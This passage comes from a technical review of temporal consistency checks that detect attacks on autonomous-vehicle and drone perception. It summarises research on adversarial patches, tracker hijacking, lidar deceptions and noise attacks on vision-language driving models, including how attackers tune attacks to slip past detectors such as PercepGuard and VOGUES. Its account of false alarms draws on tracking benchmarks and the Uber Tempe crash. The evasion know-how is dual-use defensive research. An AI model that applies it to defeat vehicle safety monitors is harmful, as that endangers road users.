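4. It matches each projected point to the nearest keypoint it actually finds there, adjusts the assumed camera position for the best fit, and averages the remaining error.

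Suppose the car's focal length is 1,000 pixels and a false reading moves its estimated position 20 centimetres to the left. A lamp post 20 metres ahead should then appear about 10 pixels further right than before, but it doesn't. Closer points are off by more, and no small adjustment fits them all.

Xu and colleagues use this error in four rules:

| Attack | Error between predicted and observed points | Further condition |
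|---|---|---|
| False motion data | Large over the whole frame | None |
| False GPS position | Small over the whole frame | The reported position jumps |
| Hidden object | Small where the object's box should be | The box has gone |
| Misclassified object | Small inside the object's box | The label has changed |

The last two rules work on objects and don't need the car to react. If a stop sign's corners and edges are still where they should be but the detector no longer reports a sign, the sign is still there and something is wrong with the detector. This catches an attack that starts partway through an approach and then stays steady, which a forecast of the car's speed could miss. It doesn't catch an attack that works from the moment the sign comes into range, because then no box disappears and no label changes.

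The rule for hidden objects would also flag ordinary misses. In the road recordings by Wang and colleagues, a detector missed a clean stop sign in about a tenth of frames at distances of 25 to 30 metres. A miss that follows a frame with a detection fits the description of a hiding attack. The check would need to wait for several misses in a row, as a tracker does.

Xu's group tested the method in the Carla simulator with Baidu's Apollo driving software, and report that it detected 99.5% of attacks with a delay of 64 to 82 milliseconds. They injected the attacks by altering messages inside Apollo, for instance by relabelling a car as a bird from frame 50 onwards. Such an attack takes full effect in a single frame, which is the easiest case for rules that look for a sudden change. Tests with a small robot vehicle and real patches on stop signs gave similar error curves.

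In fog, the detection rate fell to 0%, as it did for PercepGuard and DetectorGuard. The detector's boxes flickered and the software couldn't find reliable keypoints. On highways, the method raised false alarms because at high speed fewer points stayed in view long enough to be useful. The paper gives no false positive rate.

### When the policy has no boxes

Most end-to-end policies don't output boxes or labels, so checks on those can't be applied to them. *AD²* first measured what camera attacks do to two end-to-end policies, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the Carla simulator. The attacks were a blur that imitates sound waves shaking the camera's stabiliser, coloured strips that imitate electromagnetic interference, and faint digital noise that makes detectors report ghost objects. Lidar and the other sensors kept working normally.

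The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation. These are some of the results for Transfuser:

| Attack | Frames attacked | Driving score | Collisions | Average distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 0 | 0.23 m |
| Blur | Every frame | 0.13 | 11 | 1.47 m |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18 | 3 | 0.13 m |
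| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 2 | 0.22 m |
| Ghost objects, fainter noise | Every 4th | 1.1 | 7 | 0.38 m |
| Ghost objects, stronger noise | Every frame | 5.4 | 5 | 0.26 m |

Constant blur pushed the car out of its lane, and a steering check would probably have detected it. Blur on every fourth frame caused three collisions, though the car stayed closer to the lane centre than it did without an attack. Lane position is only one part of motion, and the car's speed might have revealed more. Still, the table suggests that a car with an end-to-end driving system can crash without steering erratically.

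The results are noisy and come from one route of 1,130 metres. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but 100 under some attacks. The decline under blur is clear, but the other rows show no regular pattern.

The detector in *AD²* takes images as input, not actions. It uses two transformers to compare cameras and successive moments. It is small, with 1.1 million parameters, and makes each decision in 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

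The detector made no errors on 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training. CyberDet, an earlier detector with about 20 times as many parameters, reached 98.1%. Even if the 1,780 attack-free samples were independent, zero false alarms among them would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17% per frame. At 20 frames a second, a rate of 0.17% would produce a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

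It is also uncertain how much the comparison over time contributes. Some test samples contain two attacked frames in a row, and two equally blurred frames are consistent with each other, so the network must recognise them by the blur itself, which was in its training data. *AD²* assumes attackers who don't know about the detector, and argues that an adaptive attacker would need sound or electromagnetic signals too precise to be practical. That argument doesn't apply to a printed patch, which the paper didn't test.

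### Comparing one plan with the next

Many newer policies output a sequence of actions for the next second or so, carry out the first few, and then plan again. Successive plans therefore overlap, and a check can compare the actions they give for the same moment. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built such a check for robot arms and mobile robots in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* and called it STAC, for statistical measures of temporal action consistency.

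The robots' policies choose actions partly at random, so two good plans can differ. A robot may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, as long as it doesn't alternate. STAC therefore draws a batch of plans at each step and measures the distance between the distributions from consecutive steps, over the period that both cover. It adds up these distances over the whole run and raises an alarm if the sum passes a threshold. The sum lets it detect a policy that is slightly unsteady throughout as well as one that makes a sudden jump.

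To set the threshold, Agia and colleagues record the final sum for each of a set of successful runs and choose a value that, for example, 95% of the sums stay below. They prove that the false positive rate is then at most 5% per run, provided that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. This guarantee is stronger than one per frame, but it depends on runs of limited length. A robot's task ends after a minute or two, whereas a car may drive for hours while the sum keeps growing. A version for cars would have to sum over a fixed window, and the guarantee would then cover only one window, not the whole journey.

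In later work on robots, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) used STAC as a baseline and found that it struggles when several different actions are reasonable, which is common in traffic. *ActProbe* (2026), also for robots, replaces the distributions with a single number, the average squared difference between the overlapping parts of two plans, and needs no extra samples. For policies that output one action at a time, it uses the squared difference between successive actions, so it could in principle run on almost any end-to-end driving policy.

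These three works concern robots that fail in unfamiliar conditions, not attackers, and tests of such measures on adversarial patches for cars are hard to find. Agia's group acknowledge the method's main gap, which is that a policy can pursue the wrong plan with complete consistency. To catch those cases, they ask a vision-language model, a large neural network that takes video and text, whether the robot is making progress. The consistency check and the model together detected over 97% of failures. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which they consider acceptable because a robot consistently pursuing the wrong plan seldom needs urgent help, but a car at 25 mph covers over 150 metres in that time.

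### A smooth drift out of the lane

Lane centring, which many production cars offer, is a hard test for all these checks. The car detects the lane lines, plans a path midway between them and steers along it. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, designed a patch that looks like a dirty road repair and bends the detected lane to one side. They attacked OpenPilot, an open-source system that drivers can install in over 80 car models.

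To push a car out of its lane, the attacker must fool many frames in a row, because OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn. In the car studied, the limit is 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. One fooled frame can change the steering by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives, which moves the car 0.3 millimetres sideways at 45 mph. Each later frame shows the road from a position that the attack has already shifted.

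Sato's group included this shift in the optimisation. At each frame, they calculated how the attacked car would steer, moved a simulated car accordingly, and transformed a recorded image to show the road from its new position. They then adjusted the patch to bend the planned path as far as possible over all frames together. A 12-metre patch optimised this way succeeded in 66% of cases, compared with none for a patch optimised for a single frame using random shifts and angles, as in expectation over transformation.

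With longer patches, the attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of 80 scenarios that the group built from recorded drives. A car leaves its lane after moving 0.735 metres sideways on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. The attack took about 0.9 seconds on average to move the car that far, while an average driver needs 2.5 seconds to react.

They also tested the safety features of a real car, a 2019 Toyota Camry. They fed the attack's effect directly into OpenPilot's lane detection output and drove at 28 mph past cardboard boxes beside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials:

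- The lane departure warning stayed silent, because it uses the same lane detection that the attack had corrupted.
- The collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.
- Automatic emergency braking never activated.

Sato and colleagues put a printed road and patch at 1:12 scale in front of a real OpenPilot camera, rather than laying a full-size patch on a road. The system steered 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had designed for. They also tried five defences that alter the image before the network processes it, such as compression and blurring, none of which examines steering or speed. When a defence left normal driving unharmed, at least 99% of attacks still succeeded.

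Published tests of this section's action checks against the dirty-road patch are also hard to find, but simple arithmetic suggests that a limit on sideways acceleration that permits lane changes would also permit the attack. Moving 0.735 metres sideways in 0.9 seconds at constant acceleration takes 1.8 metres per second squared. A brisk lane change, 3.5 metres in 3.5 seconds, reaches about the same peak.

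The forecasts by Han's group would probably not reveal it either. If straight-line extrapolation replaces ARIMA at ten steps a second, the forecast of the car's sideways position is off by about 2 centimetres one step ahead and 27 centimetres five steps ahead. Both errors are below the warning thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4, if those are in metres. Even if a warning started, the residuals would have to average 1.1 per step for their total to reach 10 by the time the car left its lane, after nine steps. The visual odometry check would find no conflict, because the car really is moving left and both the camera and the motion sensors record it.

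Comparing plans looks more promising, because the planned path comes before the steering limit. The limit spreads the change in steering over a second, but the path itself may bend as soon as the patch takes effect. These invented figures use the measure from *ActProbe*, with planned steering in degrees for the same four future moments:

| Moment | Earlier plan | New plan | Average squared difference |
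|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 |
| The patch takes effect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 30 |
| The patch keeps working | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 11, 13, 15, 17 | 1 |

The inconsistency appears in only one comparison between successive plans, after which the plans agree again. A check would have to react to that single jump, but a real bend in the road or an obstacle coming into view could cause a similar one. The jump might also be smaller, since a patch comes into view gradually and some lane detectors average over several frames. An adaptive attacker could add a penalty for differences between successive plans and bend the path a little at a time, but this would require a longer patch or result in a slower drift.

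A more dependable check would use information that the patch can't affect. If a car compared its GPS position with a map of the lanes, it would detect that it was leaving its lane, however smoothly it did so. To help on a local road, though, the comparison would have to be accurate to well under 0.285 metres.

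## Attacks that stay consistent over time

The dirty-road patch moved a car out of its lane smoothly, but only as a by-product of working against the limit on steering. A consistent attacker makes smoothness part of the goal, and looks for the pattern that minimises

average over views of (attack loss + w × implausibility).

The attack loss measures how far the system is from making the error the attacker wants. Averaging over views is called expectation over transformation. An adaptive attacker adds the implausibility term to penalize whatever a check might measure, such as an odd box shape, a jump in position or a sudden change in the vehicle's speed. The weight w sets how much attack strength the attacker will give up to look normal.

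### Moving a box in small steps

Jia and colleagues found that tracker hijacking can take as few as two or three fooled frames, but the attack makes the object appear to accelerate impossibly fast. In *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2022) developed a more gradual attack, AttrackZone, against Siamese trackers, which store a picture of the target and search each new frame for the area that most resembles it. The search favours smooth tracks. SiamRPN, for example, lowers the score of any candidate that is far from the centre of the search area or has changed much in size, according to *Banshee* (2026), a study of attacks that use sound to disturb a tracking camera's mount.

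AttrackZone, from Muller's group, projects a faint pattern onto the road, walls and vehicles around the target. The attacker chooses where the tracker's box should go, and the optimisation raises the tracker's error at the true position and lowers it at the chosen one. The attack then runs a Kalman filter on the hijacked box, and if the filter's box overlaps it by less than 70%, it discards the pattern and tries another. The attacker can also split a long move into shorter ones and match the box's size to a vehicle that could realistically move that way.

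The tracker from the earlier hijacking example (α = 0.4, β = 0.1, 30 frames a second) shows why small steps work. Suppose the attacker moves the box of a car two metres wide by two metres sideways at a constant speed. The times in this invented case span the 0.3 to 3 seconds that AttrackZone took on average:

| Time taken | Sideways speed | Largest residual | Lowest overlap between filtered and false boxes |
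|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 6.7 m/s | 37 cm | 80% |
| 1 s | 2.0 m/s | 11 cm | 94% |
| 3 s | 0.7 m/s | 4 cm | 98% |

All three moves pass the 70% test, so the constraint is loose. A check based on the limits of car motion could still flag the fastest move, since the box reaches 6.7 metres per second almost at once. The slower moves look much like a lane change or a car pulling out.

Muller's group tested AttrackZone on three trackers. The attack moved the tracking box to the intended position in 95.5% of cases on recorded video, 91.1% in the Carla simulator, and 80.8% to 89% in real scenes, depending on whether they computed the patterns on the spot or in advance. The recorded and simulated sets had only 15 videos each, so one video changes a tracker's success rate by almost seven percentage points.

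These results show that the attack gets past a Kalman filter, which smooths errors without raising an alarm. VOGUES, a later defence by several of the same researchers, is harder to pass because it checks for the target's visible parts, and a hijacked box contains none of them.

### A person who seems to walk away

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) designed *FlyTrap* to evade these newer checks. They tested it on camera drones that follow a person, not on cars. Such a drone keeps its distance by keeping the person's bounding box the same size in the picture, so it flies closer if the box shrinks. In the attack, the person opens an umbrella printed with an adversarial pattern, and the tracker's box shrinks to a small part of the umbrella.

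If the umbrella is λ times as long as the person, and the box shrinks to a fraction r of the umbrella's length, the drone stops at λ × r times its original distance. With λ = 0.6 and r = 0.5, a drone that starts 10 metres away stops at 3 metres.

The consistent version adds a different constraint for each check:

- For PercepGuard, which classifies objects from their boxes, the shrunken box keeps the proportions of a standing person.
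- For VOGUES, the pattern also has to fool an object detector and a pose estimator, so that both report a person in the same place. The false pose matches the person's pose just before the umbrella opened.
- For the check by Han and colleagues, which monitors the vehicle's own motion, the box shrinks in stages so that the drone speeds up gently.

A pedestrian 10 metres from the camera who walks away from it at 1.4 metres per second looks about 12% smaller after one second. An attack that shrinks a pedestrian's bounding box no faster than this produces the same track as a person walking away.

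Xie's group ran the first two checks on recorded videos with four trackers. These are the average shares of cases that raised an alarm:

| Check | No attack | Plain umbrella | Ordinary attack | Consistent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | Not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

They don't define a case, but the test set had only six videos, so with rates this small, a case must be a frame or a short window. Each PercepGuard verdict covers the last ten frames.

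PercepGuard therefore missed about 97% of the consistent attack. Xie and colleagues point out that the 2.8% alarm rate is below the 5% false alarm rate in PercepGuard's original tests. But that 5% came from whole tracks in driving video with five classes. In Xie and colleagues' own attack-free videos, the rate was 0.7%, so the attack still raised alarms about four times as often as normal tracking. They also swap the original rates, assigning the 99% true alarm rate to attack-free input and the 5% false alarm rate to attacks.

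The study used the released PercepGuard network with boxes as its only input. The version that also takes the ego vehicle's speed might have done better. If a drone flies towards a person at 5 metres per second and the person's box doesn't grow, the person must be running away at about the same speed. The study didn't test this, and a slower pull would make the implied speed less suspicious.

The attack did much worse against VOGUES. More than half of the cases still raised an alarm, 14 times the rate without an attack. A rule that waits until a quarter of recent frames look wrong would probably separate attacked cases from normal ones. Xie's group instead compare the attack with a plain umbrella, which raised more alarms on three of the four trackers. They argue that a usable check has to tolerate people with umbrellas, and a check loosened that far would probably let the attack through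 too.

This seems right for umbrellas, but it is of little help in judging a patch on a vehicle, where the harmless equivalent would be a plain poster. The comparison also depends on how Xie's group rebuilt VOGUES. They trained their own network to check how a pose changes over time, because the VOGUES designers had not released theirs, and they adapted the method from many tracked objects to one.

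For the third check, they used a drone simulator. They fitted the forecasts by Han and colleagues to one attack-free flight, then tested them on an attacked flight and a second attack-free one, each lasting about 13 seconds. The attacked flight raised no alarm at any warning threshold they tried, even those at which the second attack-free flight did. They explain that a single-object tracker is designed to give steady output, so the drone moves smoothly even under attack. They tested only one flight of each kind, so chance could account for part of the difference.

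None of the three evasion tests used a printed umbrella. Xie's group printed umbrellas and tested them outdoors, but designed those patterns to shrink the box as far as possible, without the consistency constraints.

### Small errors at the right moment

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that got past PercepGuard without a consistency term. It targets the module that forecasts where other vehicles will go, in a car that uses lidar. The attacker places a few ordinary objects, such as sheets of cardboard, around a parked car. The extra lidar points slightly shift the parked car's bounding box and turn it. The module then predicts that the parked car will pull out, and the ego vehicle brakes, speeds up or changes lane to avoid it.

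The forecasting networks take an object's last five states, and Lou's group found that the latest one matters most. Without an attack, the parked car's forecast path was on average 6.3 metres from the ego vehicle's planned path. Changing only the latest state reduced this distance to 2.7 metres for one network and 3.9 metres for another. Changing only a state three steps earlier left the first network's distance at 6.1 metres. The attacker can therefore concentrate the attack on the moment when the ego vehicle reaches a chosen point on the road. Lou's group optimised over a range of speeds so that the attack would work however fast the ego vehicle arrived.

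The tests of the attack covered 100 recorded nuScenes scenes at four speeds each. When the attacker could make 2,000 trial runs of the driving software, up to 63% of the forecasts crossed the ego vehicle's planned path. With 100 trial runs, the figure was 40%.

PercepGuard flagged 4 (1%) of the 400 attacked scenes from the smaller run. The box moves by at most about a metre, keeps roughly the size of a car and never changes its label. Pulling out from the kerb is also normal behaviour for a car, so a check that compares motion with class has little to detect.

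Some of the boxes are physically impossible in another respect, because their heading can reverse from one frame to the next. Lou and colleagues built a check on this. A car with wheelbase L, speed v and maximum steering angle θ can turn between two frames by at most

Δh = v × Δt × tan(θ) / L.

Lou's group set L to 2.5 metres and the steering limit θ to one radian (57 degrees). With these settings, a car that seems to move at 2 metres per second could turn about 36 degrees in half a second, far less than the 180 degrees of a reversed heading. The check raises an alarm when at least two frames exceed this turning limit, and replaces the impossible states with predicted ones. It flagged 178 of the 400 scenes (44.5%) and cut the share of crossing forecasts from 40% to 25%. More than half of the attacks passed the check, although they had not been designed to. Most cars can't steer as far as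 57 degrees, so a tighter limit might catch more. Lou's group tested the check only on attacked scenes, so its false positive rate is unknown.

The attack also worked in tests with a real lidar-equipped car, two A3 cardboard sheets and a parked Tesla. It changed the planned path by more than a metre in 18 of 20 drives at 5 or 10 km/h, while randomly placed sheets did so in none of ten drives. Lou's group ran the driving software on recorded sensor data after the drives, so the car did not follow the changed paths.

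### Driving models that describe video

Some experimental driving systems pass video to a vision-language model, which describes the scene or recommends an action in words. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes an attack on such a model that adds faint noise to the moving parts of the picture, optimised to make the model's features for successive frames less alike. Despite the paper's title, this is the opposite of a steady attack like FlyTrap. It aims to disrupt the model's understanding of the order of events, for example whether a pedestrian crossed before or after a car stopped.

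They crafted the noise on other models and then tried it on three target models, using 800 driving clips from BDD100K:

| Target model | Noise aimed at single frames | With the temporal stage added |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45% | 84.2% |
| Dolphins, trained for driving | 46.9% | 46.2% |

Bin Jahlan and colleagues count an attack as a success if the model's description of the attacked clip shares less than half of its words with its description of the clean clip. A model can reword a description without changing its meaning, so a success does not show that the car would drive differently. They compared one answer for each clip and did not measure how much a model's answers vary when it receives the same clean clip twice. Any such variation would raise the success rate.

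The paper includes no test of a temporal check or any other defence against the attack. The attack makes successive frames less alike, so a check that compares frames might flag more than it would under an ordinary attack. The noise is digital, so an attacker would need access to the video inside the car. Of the earlier attacks reviewed in the paper, the closest to one that stays consistent over time is a camouflage pattern described as robust to changes of viewpoint and scale. Published tests of temporal checks against such patterns on vision-language models are hard to find.

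### Scoring a check against an attacker who stays below the threshold

The true positive rate is a poor measure against an attacker who knows the alarm threshold and can keep every residual below it, because every check then scores zero. Checks still differ in how much harm they allow such an attacker to do. For industrial control systems, *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina et al., 2016) proposes plotting the most damage an attacker can do in a given time without an alarm against the average time between false alarms. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. A lower threshold restricts the attacker more but causes more frequent false alarms. One check is better than another if it allows less damage for the same average time between false alarms.

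The tracker from the earlier example can serve as an illustration. Suppose a check raises an alarm when the sideways residual of a tracked car exceeds a threshold τ. In ordinary driving, the residuals are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The attacker fully controls the reported box and places it exactly τ to the left of the tracker's prediction in every frame. After n frames the track has moved by

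τ × (αn + βn(n − 1)/2),

which is 55.5 τ after one second. The choice of threshold then gives:

| Threshold τ | Average time between false alarms | Undetected shift after one second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 0.7 seconds | 2.2 m |
| 6 cm | 12 seconds | 3.3 m |
| 8 cm | 9 minutes | 4.4 m |
| 10 cm | 16 hours | 5.6 m |

Even a threshold that causes a false alarm every 12 seconds lets the attacker move a car's box by about the width of a lane in one second. The check fails because the tracker predicts each position from boxes that the attacker has already moved, so the prediction follows the attack. A true positive rate measured on sudden attacks would not reveal this weakness, since all four thresholds would catch a one-metre jump immediately.

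A fixed limit on motion works better. If the check raised an alarm whenever a car appeared to accelerate sideways at more than 3 metres per second squared, the attacker could move a stationary car's box by at most 1.5 metres in the first second. Errors in the boxes would sometimes make a car appear to exceed that limit without an attack, so a designer would have to measure the false alarm rate before adding the check to the same plot.

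The measure of damage depends on the attack. It could be metres of false movement for a hijacked track or metres of drift for a lane attack. If a sign stays hidden from the start, the attack leaves no residual, so the curve is flat across thresholds.

Published curves of this kind for driving perception are hard to find, but two of the results above provide parts of one. In the drone simulation by Xie and colleagues, the attack went undetected even at some thresholds low enough to cause a false alarm during a 13-second flight without an attack. Lou and colleagues measured the damage that remained with their heading check running (25% of forecasts crossed the planned path), but not the time between false alarms.

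### What consistency costs the attacker

Defenders often reply that the need to stay consistent makes an attack weaker or harder to carry out. Xie's group measured part of this effect. They scored each attack by the share of frames in which the tracker locked confidently onto a small enough box inside the umbrella, averaged over a range of size and confidence limits. The average score over four trackers was 53.6% without consistency constraints, 57.3% with the PercepGuard constraint, and 48.0% with the VOGUES constraint. The largest loss for any tracker was about 10 points, and one tracker became easier to attack under both constraints. The constraints therefore weakened the attacks little here, but the attacks were not fully consistent, because VOGUES still raised some alarms.

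In PercepGuard's adaptive tests, by contrast, at most about 13% of patch attacks fooled both networks. The difference probably comes from the false track that each attacker needed. In PercepGuard's tests, the attacker had to give a car the bounding boxes of a pedestrian, which real cars don't produce. The umbrella makes a person look like a person further away, and the cardboard makes a parked car look like one about to pull out. Both tracks are normal for people and cars, so making them plausible takes little extra effort.

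The attacker needs to know more about the target tracker. When patterns optimised for one of the four trackers Xie's group tested were used on the other three, the average success rate fell to 13.1% for the basic umbrella and 4.0% for the version designed to keep pulling the drone closer as it approached. Xie's group acknowledge a trade-off between pulling the drone continuously and working on unknown trackers.

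The only umbrella that worked on commercial drones was a basic one, without the constraints that defeated PercepGuard. Its pattern resembled a standing person. In ten flights with each drone, it drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro to within 9 metres six times, and caused a DJI Neo to crash six times and a HoverAir eight times.

AttrackZone transferred much better. A pattern made on any of the three trackers tested worked on the others in 93% to 100% of recorded videos. But Muller and colleagues used three versions of the same design, built on the same kind of network, so this doesn't show that the attack would work on an unrelated tracker. The lidar attack fell between the two, with up to 31% of forecasts crossing the planned path when the attacker optimised on a different forecasting network.

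These attacks also have physical requirements. AttrackZone needs surfaces that a projector can light across 63% to 82% of the scene, and a camera or lidar that matches the victim's view. The lidar attack needs its cardboard sheets in the right place. It worked in three of five drives when the sheets were 10 centimetres off, and in one of five when they were 30 centimetres off. When the ego vehicle drove a metre to the left of the expected line, the attack worked in two of five drives, and a metre to the right, in three of five. Five drives are too few to give exact rates, but an attacker can't control where in the lane the victim drives.

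The drone results don't carry over directly to cars. The drone follows its target, so its view of the umbrella stays much the same, and the person can keep pointing the umbrella at the camera. Xie's group varied the viewing angle by only 5 degrees in each direction when they optimised the pattern. A car passes a roadside pattern within a few seconds, while the pattern's angle and size change quickly. The drone's distance control in their tests also relied on one box from one camera, whereas many cars have radar or lidar that would measure the real distance. The driving platforms described earlier also track every object in view rather than a single chosen one, which gives an attacker more boxes to keep consistent.

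The lidar attack is closer to real driving, since Lou's group used driving software and a road vehicle. It also suggests a limit to the argument that having to stay consistent makes attacks harder, because an attack that never produces an unusual track for a car avoids the class-based check without any extra effort to stay consistent.

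## False alarms in ordinary driving

The umbrella and cardboard attacks avoid alarms because the tracks they produce look like ordinary traffic. But a temporal check may also raise a false alarm when a detection drops out, a label changes or a track breaks, all of which happen on roads with no attacker. How often it raises false alarms depends on how unsteady perception normally is and how many objects a car passes in an hour.

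### Flicker without an attacker

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, tested how much a network's answer changes between frames that look the same to a person. They took 3,139 video clips from two public collections, chose an anchor frame from each, and collected up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Reviewers then removed every neighbouring frame that differed noticeably from its anchor, for example through blur or fast movement.

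They scored each network once on the anchors and once on the worst frame of each set, so a single mistake among about 20 similar frames counted as a failure. Across 45 image classifiers, the median loss of accuracy was 16 points on one collection and 10 on the other. Three object detectors lost a median of 14 points of average precision. The boxes were unstable as well as the labels. When scored only on box position, a standard Faster R-CNN detector still fell from 76.6 to 64.2.

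One classifier trained further on video got 84.8% of anchor frames right, but only 70.2% when scored on the worst frame near each anchor. So in roughly one clip in seven, it classified the anchor correctly but misclassified a nearly identical frame within a third of a second of it. These networks are now old, and the clips did not show driving. Worst-frame scoring also doesn't show how many of the 20 frames were misclassified.

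In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) describe a rule for detecting flicker that can be checked with a few dozen lines of code. By default, an object may appear or disappear at most once within a window of T seconds. An object that comes into view passes, but one that appears, vanishes and appears again breaks the rule. They tested the rule on night-time video from a street camera and examined 50 of the flagged cases by hand. The detector had made a real mistake in 96% of them. For a companion rule that flags brief appearances, the figure was 88%.

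This was a good result for Kang's group, who wanted to find the detector's mistakes. For a check meant to find attackers, nearly all of those flags would be false alarms, since nobody was attacking the street camera.

More recent figures come from tracking benchmarks, which count two kinds of break. As *FutrTrack* (2025) defines them, an identity switch occurs when the tracker wrongly reassigns an object's identity, and a fragmentation when an object's track breaks within a sequence. The nuScenes validation set, on which most groups report these counts, has 150 scenes of about 20 seconds, according to *Bridging Perspectives* (2025). That makes 50 minutes of city driving, so the counts convert easily to rates:

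| Tracker | Input | Identity switches | Per minute | Fragmentations | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANMOT, steadiest version | Lidar | 190 | 3.8 | 285 | 5.7 |
| Poly-MOT | Lidar | 235 | 4.7 | 295 | 5.9 |
| MCTrack | Lidar | 275 | 5.5 | Not reported | |
| IMM-MOT | Lidar | 326 | 6.5 | Not reported | |
| MomAD | Cameras | 853 | 17.1 | Not reported | |
| UniAD | Cameras | 906 | 18.1 | Not reported | |

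The lidar rows come from *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026), and the camera rows from Wizwand's *Multi-Object Tracking on nuScenes v1.0-trainval (val)*, a third-party collection of benchmark results. The camera models are end-to-end driving systems, and their tracks are also worse because they find only about half of the objects.

A single event can count as both a switch and a fragmentation, so Poly-MOT breaks between 6 and 11 tracks a minute, depending on how much the two counts overlap. Its 235 switches equal about 0.3% of the 84,000 boxes it matched correctly, but they occur on average once every 13 seconds of driving. Many of them will be behind the car or across the street, where they don't matter to the planner, but a check that watches every track would have to evaluate them all.

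The counts also leave out the fastest flicker because nuScenes has labels only twice a second, which is why Kang's group did not use the flicker rule on nuScenes.

An identity switch that joins a cyclist's boxes to a pedestrian's produces one track that changes shape halfway, which a classifier like PercepGuard may well put in the wrong class. A fragmentation looks like the sudden disappearance that Xu and colleagues treat as a sign of a hiding attack.

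### What breaks a track

Occlusion is the most familiar cause of false alarms. In video at 30 frames a second, a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van for one second is missing from 30 frames. A tracker with a reserved age of 60 frames keeps her track through the gap, while one with a reserved age of 5 drops it and starts a new one when she reappears. In a comparison between frames, her disappearance and return look like a hiding attack followed by an appearing attack. *PlugTrack* (2025), a tracking method tested on crowds and dancers, also lists rapid changes of motion and crowded scenes as hard cases.

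Distant objects are harder to detect consistently because they cover few pixels and return few lidar points. In the road recordings by Wang and colleagues, the detector missed a clean stop sign in 47.7% of frames at 30 to 35 metres. A car at 25 mph crosses those five metres in about nine frames, and if the misses were independent, the detection would appear or vanish about four times. *A2RL Vmax* (2026), a dataset from autonomous racing, shows a similar effect in object tracking. When the researchers extended the range from 80 to 130 metres, identity switches and fragmentations almost doubled, though the amount of data grew by only 20%. Racing cars close on each other much faster than road traffic does, so the effect on ordinary roads could be smaller.

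Bad weather and glare make the detector itself worse. *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports that one lidar detector scores 58% on nuScenes but 33% on TruckScenes, a set of recordings from lorries. It attributes the gap to harder conditions, though the placement of sensors on a lorry may also have played a part. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has raised concerns about Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving software. It wrote that the software's performance degrades significantly in glare and airborne obscurants, and that in the crashes it reviewed, the software gave no alert about the camera's condition until immediately before impact, if at all.

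A low frame rate makes matching harder. At two frames a second, a car ahead that is closing at 10 metres per second gets 5 metres closer between frames, which is more than its own length. Its old and new boxes then don't overlap unless the tracker has predicted the motion well. At 20 frames a second, the car gets only half a metre closer between frames.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had classified her. The car had radar, lidar and eleven cameras, and none reported a fault.

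| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
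| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and past positions, but whenever the class changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. It predicted that an unknown object with no past positions would stay still. Once the label for the woman crossing the road had held for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel straight ahead, as a vehicle or bicycle in that lane usually does. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only for an object that it kept classifying as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The car had therefore been detecting her as she walked steadily across the road for over four seconds before it predicted that she would be in its way.

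At that point, 1.2 seconds before impact, the software began what Uber called action suppression, holding back the brakes for one second while it checked that the danger was real. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The software gave the operator no alert when the delay began, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

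Temporal checks look for label changes like these. Kang's default rule, with a two-second window, would have flagged this track 4.2 seconds before impact, when the label went from "vehicle" to "other" and back. Kang and colleagues cite the crash as one reason for writing such rules. In adversarial detection, though, the flag would have been a false positive because there was no attacker.

That makes the usual definition of a false alarm a little misleading. Some alarms raised when there is no attack, including this one, point to a fault that the car should respond to. But the same rule would flag flicker on parked cars, distant signs and pedestrians on the far pavement, and the car can't tell from the flicker alone whether it needs to respond.

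### One real alarm in 50,000

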